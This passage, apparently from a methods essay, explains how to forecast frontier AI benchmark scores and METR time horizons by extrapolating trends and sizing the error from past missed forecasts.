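At the Earth's distance of 0.6 standard deviations, the same doubt would raise the error only from 0.31 to 0.33.

If the ensemble has plenty of models near its upper end, it seems reasonable to treat the line as well established up to the strongest existing model and to start the doubt there. If that model is 2 standard deviations above the average, the slope can go wrong only over the remaining 2, so the error is 0.54 logits and the range is 49 to 89%. Often, though, the ensemble has only a few models near its upper end, all from the same one or two developers.

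Forecasting x adds error. If you can predict the new model's capability only to within half a standard deviation, the total error rises from 0.88 to 0.96 logits and the range becomes 29 to 95%. In this example, uncertainty about the slope matters much more than uncertainty about x, but that depends on the invented value of 0.2. Real forecasts could provide a better value.

### Forecasting the predictor from the calendar

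Training compute would be a natural predictor, but developers no longer publish it for most frontier models. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, start from the release date instead. Their method has two steps:

1. Fit a straight line from release date to a general measure of capability, using only models that no earlier model had beaten.
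2. Fit an S-shaped curve from that measure to the harder benchmark, using all the models.

They use all the models in the second step because they assume that frontier models follow the same relation between capability and benchmark score as the rest. This assumption, which they state openly, is conditional exchangeability.

They tried two measures of capability. One was the first principal component of the benchmark scores, which Ruan and colleagues had used, and the other was Elo ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two chatbots' answers and vote for the better one.

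They tested six versions of the method on 38 models, which they divided into four groups by release date. They fitted each version to the first group and predicted the second, then fitted it to the first two and predicted the third, and so on. When they predicted the benchmark directly, the typical error for frontier models was 12.5 percentage points from release date and 11.9 from compute. Adding an intermediate step reduced the error from release date to 8.2 points with the principal component and 9.5 with Elo. But when they started from compute, using Elo as the intermediate step raised the error to 19.7 points.

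Some of these tests extrapolated only two months ahead, and Pimpale and colleagues say they have little evidence about longer periods. Their actual forecasts, published in February 2025, extended eleven months ahead, to January 2026. These forecasts used Elo because nearly all frontier models had an Elo rating.

They made two forecasts for most benchmarks, because an agent's score depends on both the model and its *scaffold*, the software that gives the model tools and manages its attempts. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% with a simple scaffold and 62% with the best public one. The difference is 1.2 logits, four times the residual spread in the invented example. A forecast that doesn't specify the scaffold could be right or wrong for reasons unrelated to the model.

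| Benchmark | January 2026 forecast, simple scaffold | Best scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 54% | 87% |
| Cybench (computer security) | 55% | 66% |
| RE-Bench (AI research engineering, expert = 1) | 0.73 | no forecast |

The clearest comparison is on SWE-bench Verified. In August 2025 the best score was about 75%, according to a commenter on tdo's *tdko's Shortform* (2025), a forum thread. That November, Anthropic reported 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5, which was among the highest scores going into January. The forecast of 87% was therefore about six points too high, less than the typical backtest error of 9.5 points.

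Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their forecasts might be too low, because they fitted almost everything to models that improved through more training rather than to *reasoning models*, which work through a problem at length before answering. One possible reason the forecasts were too high instead is that they assumed a perfect model could score 100%. Some benchmarks contain faulty questions that no model can reliably get right, so scores level off earlier than the curve predicts.

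### When the predictor stops moving

The same levelling off is a bigger problem in a predictor. On a benchmark of 500 questions, an improvement of one logit takes a model from 50% to 73%, which is easy to see, but it takes a stronger model only from 98% to 99.3%, or about six more correct answers. Chance variation in which questions a model gets right gives the score a standard error of 0.10 logits at 70% and 0.32 logits at 98%.

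Once a benchmark *saturates* like this, as six of Ruan and colleagues' eight did, new models have nearly the same x while their performance on harder tasks keeps rising. A curve fitted to older models will then underestimate the newer ones, although the relationship between capability and performance on the hard task may not have changed.

Elo ratings have no maximum, so they avoid the problem, but a model's rating is meaningful only relative to the other models in the pool. Pimpale and colleagues suggest reading a forecast rating as a measure of how good a model would be if people compared it with today's models.

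Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, join easy and hard benchmarks into a single scale. They assume that model m's score on benchmark b is

score = σ(α_b (C_m − D_b))

where σ is the S-shaped curve, C_m the model's capability, D_b the benchmark's difficulty and α_b how steeply scores on it rise. If C equals D, the model scores 50%. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared through models that took both tests. Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The research organisation Epoch AI publishes a regularly updated version, with different units, as the Epoch Capabilities Index.

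This solves the problem only as long as someone keeps adding harder benchmarks. It is also least certain at the top of the scale, which matters most for forecasting frontier models. Nearly all models score close to zero on the newest benchmarks, and Ho and colleagues think they probably overestimated how hard those benchmarks are.

### Two slopes in one record

On Ho and colleagues' scale, the best model's capability rose by 0.55 units a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.45 to 0.67. The yearly rise is about the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, two OpenAI models released six months apart in 2025.

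They then looked for a change in the growth rate and found one in April 2024. Capability grew by 0.352 units a year before then and by 0.689 afterwards, almost twice as fast. Both rates are outside the interval of 0.45 to 0.67, which only measures how precisely the data determine the slope if it stays constant.

Ho and colleagues convert capability to *time horizon*, a measure of how long a task a model can manage. An increase of ΔC in capability multiplies the time horizon by exp(3.69 ΔC). After three years, growth at 0.689 units per year would leave a model 1.01 units ahead of one that had grown at 0.352, and its time horizon would be about 40 times as long.

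The evidence for the break is not overwhelming. When Ho and colleagues ran their detection method on artificial data with no acceleration, it still reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average. But METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, found a similar change in its own time-horizon data for 2024, which makes a false alarm less likely.

Ho and colleagues also found that a forecaster extending the trend from autumn 2024 would have slightly underestimated the next year's models. They deliberately chose a date close to the worst case, just as reasoning models were arriving. Every model that advanced the frontier after that date was a reasoning model, starting with OpenAI's o1. This makes it a good test, because a forecast based on older models can't account for a new training method. The small error is somewhat reassuring, though part of the acceleration had already happened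 by then, so the fitted trend may have included some of it.

More recent readings of the index depend on whose models it includes. iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports a pace of 16.4 points a year since August 2025 in OpenAI's version, 17% faster than Epoch's estimate of 14 since late 2024. METR studied Anthropic's internal data and found a much larger change. The Indian Express reports in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* that, by Anthropic's version of the index, the company's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8).

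Part of the difference comes from unreleased models. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* notes that the estimate was about 1.7 before METR added the newest internal models. He says that with public models alone, one could argue for a single jump in early 2026 and otherwise no change of pace. METR warned that the earlier period may have been unusually slow, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Anthropic was also partly catching up with its rivals, and a company that is catching up can improve faster than the frontier. To forecast the best public model, I would give more weight to the figures of 14 and 16.4.

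### METR's time horizon after a year

METR's measure is based on how long skilled people take to complete each of a large set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and computer security. METR fits a curve to each model's success rate as the human time increases. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. The model's chance of success on a particular task of that length may be much higher or lower. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes on METR's first set of tasks. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

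*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced the measure and found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months (207 days) since 2019. It also reported that the doubling time may have shortened to about four months in 2024. The best model at the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet from February 2025, had a horizon of about an hour.

A forecaster using the long-run trend would have doubled one hour every 207 days. Claude Opus 4.6 came out 346 days later, in February 2026, so the forecast would have been 2^(346/207) = 3.2 hours. METR estimated about 12 hours.

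There is now a second check, because METR published results with much longer tasks in November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, which I take as 40 hours, and that the doubling time is now about 3.6 months.

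| | February 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast with a 207-day doubling | 3.2 hours | 6.4 hours |
| Forecast with a 4-month doubling | 7 hours | 24 hours |
| METR's estimate | about 12 hours | about 40 hours |

The long-run forecast was too low by a factor of nearly 4 in February and about 6 in September. You'd expect the error to grow like this if the slope was wrong. If only the starting value had been wrong, the factor would have stayed the same.

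Some of the forecast's error comes from changes in the tasks. METR switched to a larger set in January 2026, between the forecast and the first outcome. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that the switch lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%. It also shortened the estimated doubling time since 2024 from 109 to 89 days, which raised the implied growth per year from tenfold to seventeenfold. But even if the new tasks raised the figure for Claude Opus 4.6 by 55%, the figure without that increase would still be about 2.4 times the forecast.

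Errors in timing the humans threaten the trend less. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data with the uncertainty in human times included. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, although a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that lengthens every task by the same proportion raises the whole trend line without changing its slope. METR may have recruited more skilled people for the harder tasks, which could change the slope, but ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to check this.

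*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) raises a different problem with the scale. Tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI models than tasks that take 2 minutes. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. A model that improves at a constant rate will therefore move quickly from 2 to 30 minutes and then appear to slow down. Frontier models moved through that range between 2023 and early 2025, so some of the apparent speed-up in 2024 may come from the scale. This effect can't explain the miss in February 2026, though, because the growth from 1 hour to 12 hours was all above the 30-minute mark.

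Forecasts of a slowdown have not done well so far. Early in 2026, *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* predicted that growth would probably drop back in 2026 or 2027, once developers were already using a sizeable share of their compute for reinforcement learning (training by reward for successful attempts). A doubling time of 3.6 months is still tenfold growth a year. The prediction has another year to run, and its reasoning about compute may still be right.

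A related forecast failed much sooner. Using data up to April 2026, researchers estimated how long a task models could do without first writing out their reasoning. Their median forecast was that this horizon could exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and would reach about 30 minutes by 2030. GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026, and *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts its horizon at probably 15 to 40 minutes. The range is wide because the model scored near the top of the test, so saturation affects this estimate too.

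### Setting the allowance from past misses

These misses are the evidence that the invented slope allowance of 0.2 lacked. An analyst can collect them deliberately:

1. **State the response exactly.** Say which benchmark and scaffold you mean, and whether the target is the best model by anyone or the next one from a particular developer.
2. **Choose a past date and discard everything later.** That includes later benchmarks and revised scores, as well as later models. Pimpale and colleagues recalculated their principal component at each date for this reason.
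3. **Forecast as far ahead as you now want to forecast.** Success over two months says little about two years.
4. **Make the forecast twice,** once with the predictor you would have forecast at the time and once with the value it turned out to have. Any miss that remains in the second version comes from the curve.
5. **Divide each miss by the distance of the extrapolation.** This gives the error in the slope. Repeat for several dates and use the typical size as the standard deviation of the target's slope.
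6. **Add it to the interval.** For a distance L and a slope allowance τ, the standard error is √(s²(1 + 1/n + d) + L²τ²), plus the predictor's own error if you had to forecast it.

METR's horizon is a simple example because the only predictor is the date, which needs no forecasting. The method tested here is the four-month trend, which missed by 0.75 doublings after 0.95 years and by about the same amount after 1.5 years. Its slope was therefore wrong by 0.8 doublings a year over the shorter period and 0.5 over the longer one. The larger figure is the more cautious one to use.

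Starting from 40 hours and doubling every 3.6 months gives a forecast of 400 hours, or ten working weeks, for September 2027. A slope error of 0.8 doublings a year makes the 95% range about 3 to 30 working weeks.

If growth fell back to its pace before 2024, about threefold a year, the result would be three weeks, at the bottom of this range. If the pace doubled again, as it roughly did in 2024, the result would be 100 weeks, far above the top. Given what METR found inside Anthropic, a careful forecaster would probably raise the upper end.

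The range is also calculated as if many backtests had established the 0.8. The two misses overlap in time and both were too low, so they amount to little more than one observation. The textbook multiplier for a 95% range is 12.7 instead of 2 when the standard deviation is estimated from a single miss. With two independent misses it is 4.3, and with five it is 2.6. Multiplying 0.8 by 12.7 gives about ten doublings in either direction, which is too wide to be useful as a forecast. The usable range of 3 to 30 weeks therefore depends on a judgement that future changes of pace will be about as large as the recent ones, and the forecaster should say so.

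More cutoff dates would help, but they can only reveal kinds of change that have already happened. METR makes a similar point about whether growth will level off. A curve with a ceiling looks exponential at first, so small differences in the early data can put the estimated ceiling almost anywhere.

### Where the support runs out

METR's horizons also show that a trend can continue beyond the range that existing tasks can measure. In May 2026 METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* added a warning that readings above 16 hours were unreliable because the tasks available at the time were too short. Until METR had longer tasks, nobody could have checked a forecast of 40 hours. The backtests above cover about 18 months and growth from 1 hour to 40. A forecast of 400 hours for September 2027 stays within that time span but goes well beyond 40 hours, where no one has tested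 the trend.

The kind of task also limits extrapolation. METR's main tasks have answers that a program can check, but its November update also included work that needs more judgement. In one task, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A trend in checkable tasks gives little basis for forecasting when models will get better at such work.

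The gap between extrapolated and measured performance is large even within AI research. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam used data from OpenAI and Google on how often their agents complete real internal tasks to estimate the task length at which they succeed 80% of the time. This was about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google, while horizons extrapolated from the Epoch index were 33 and 41 times as long. Naam had to adjust OpenAI's figures for unclear instructions and broken tools. Also, METR's task lengths are based on people who were new to the tasks, whereas a company's own researchers know the work. These differences explain part of the gap, but Naam doubts that they explain all of it.

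A forecaster who cares about real tasks should fit the trend in those tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that its agents' success on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. Researchers may have changed what they delegate as the agents improved, so the October tasks may not be comparable with the March ones. If the agents were given harder work, the figures understate their improvement.
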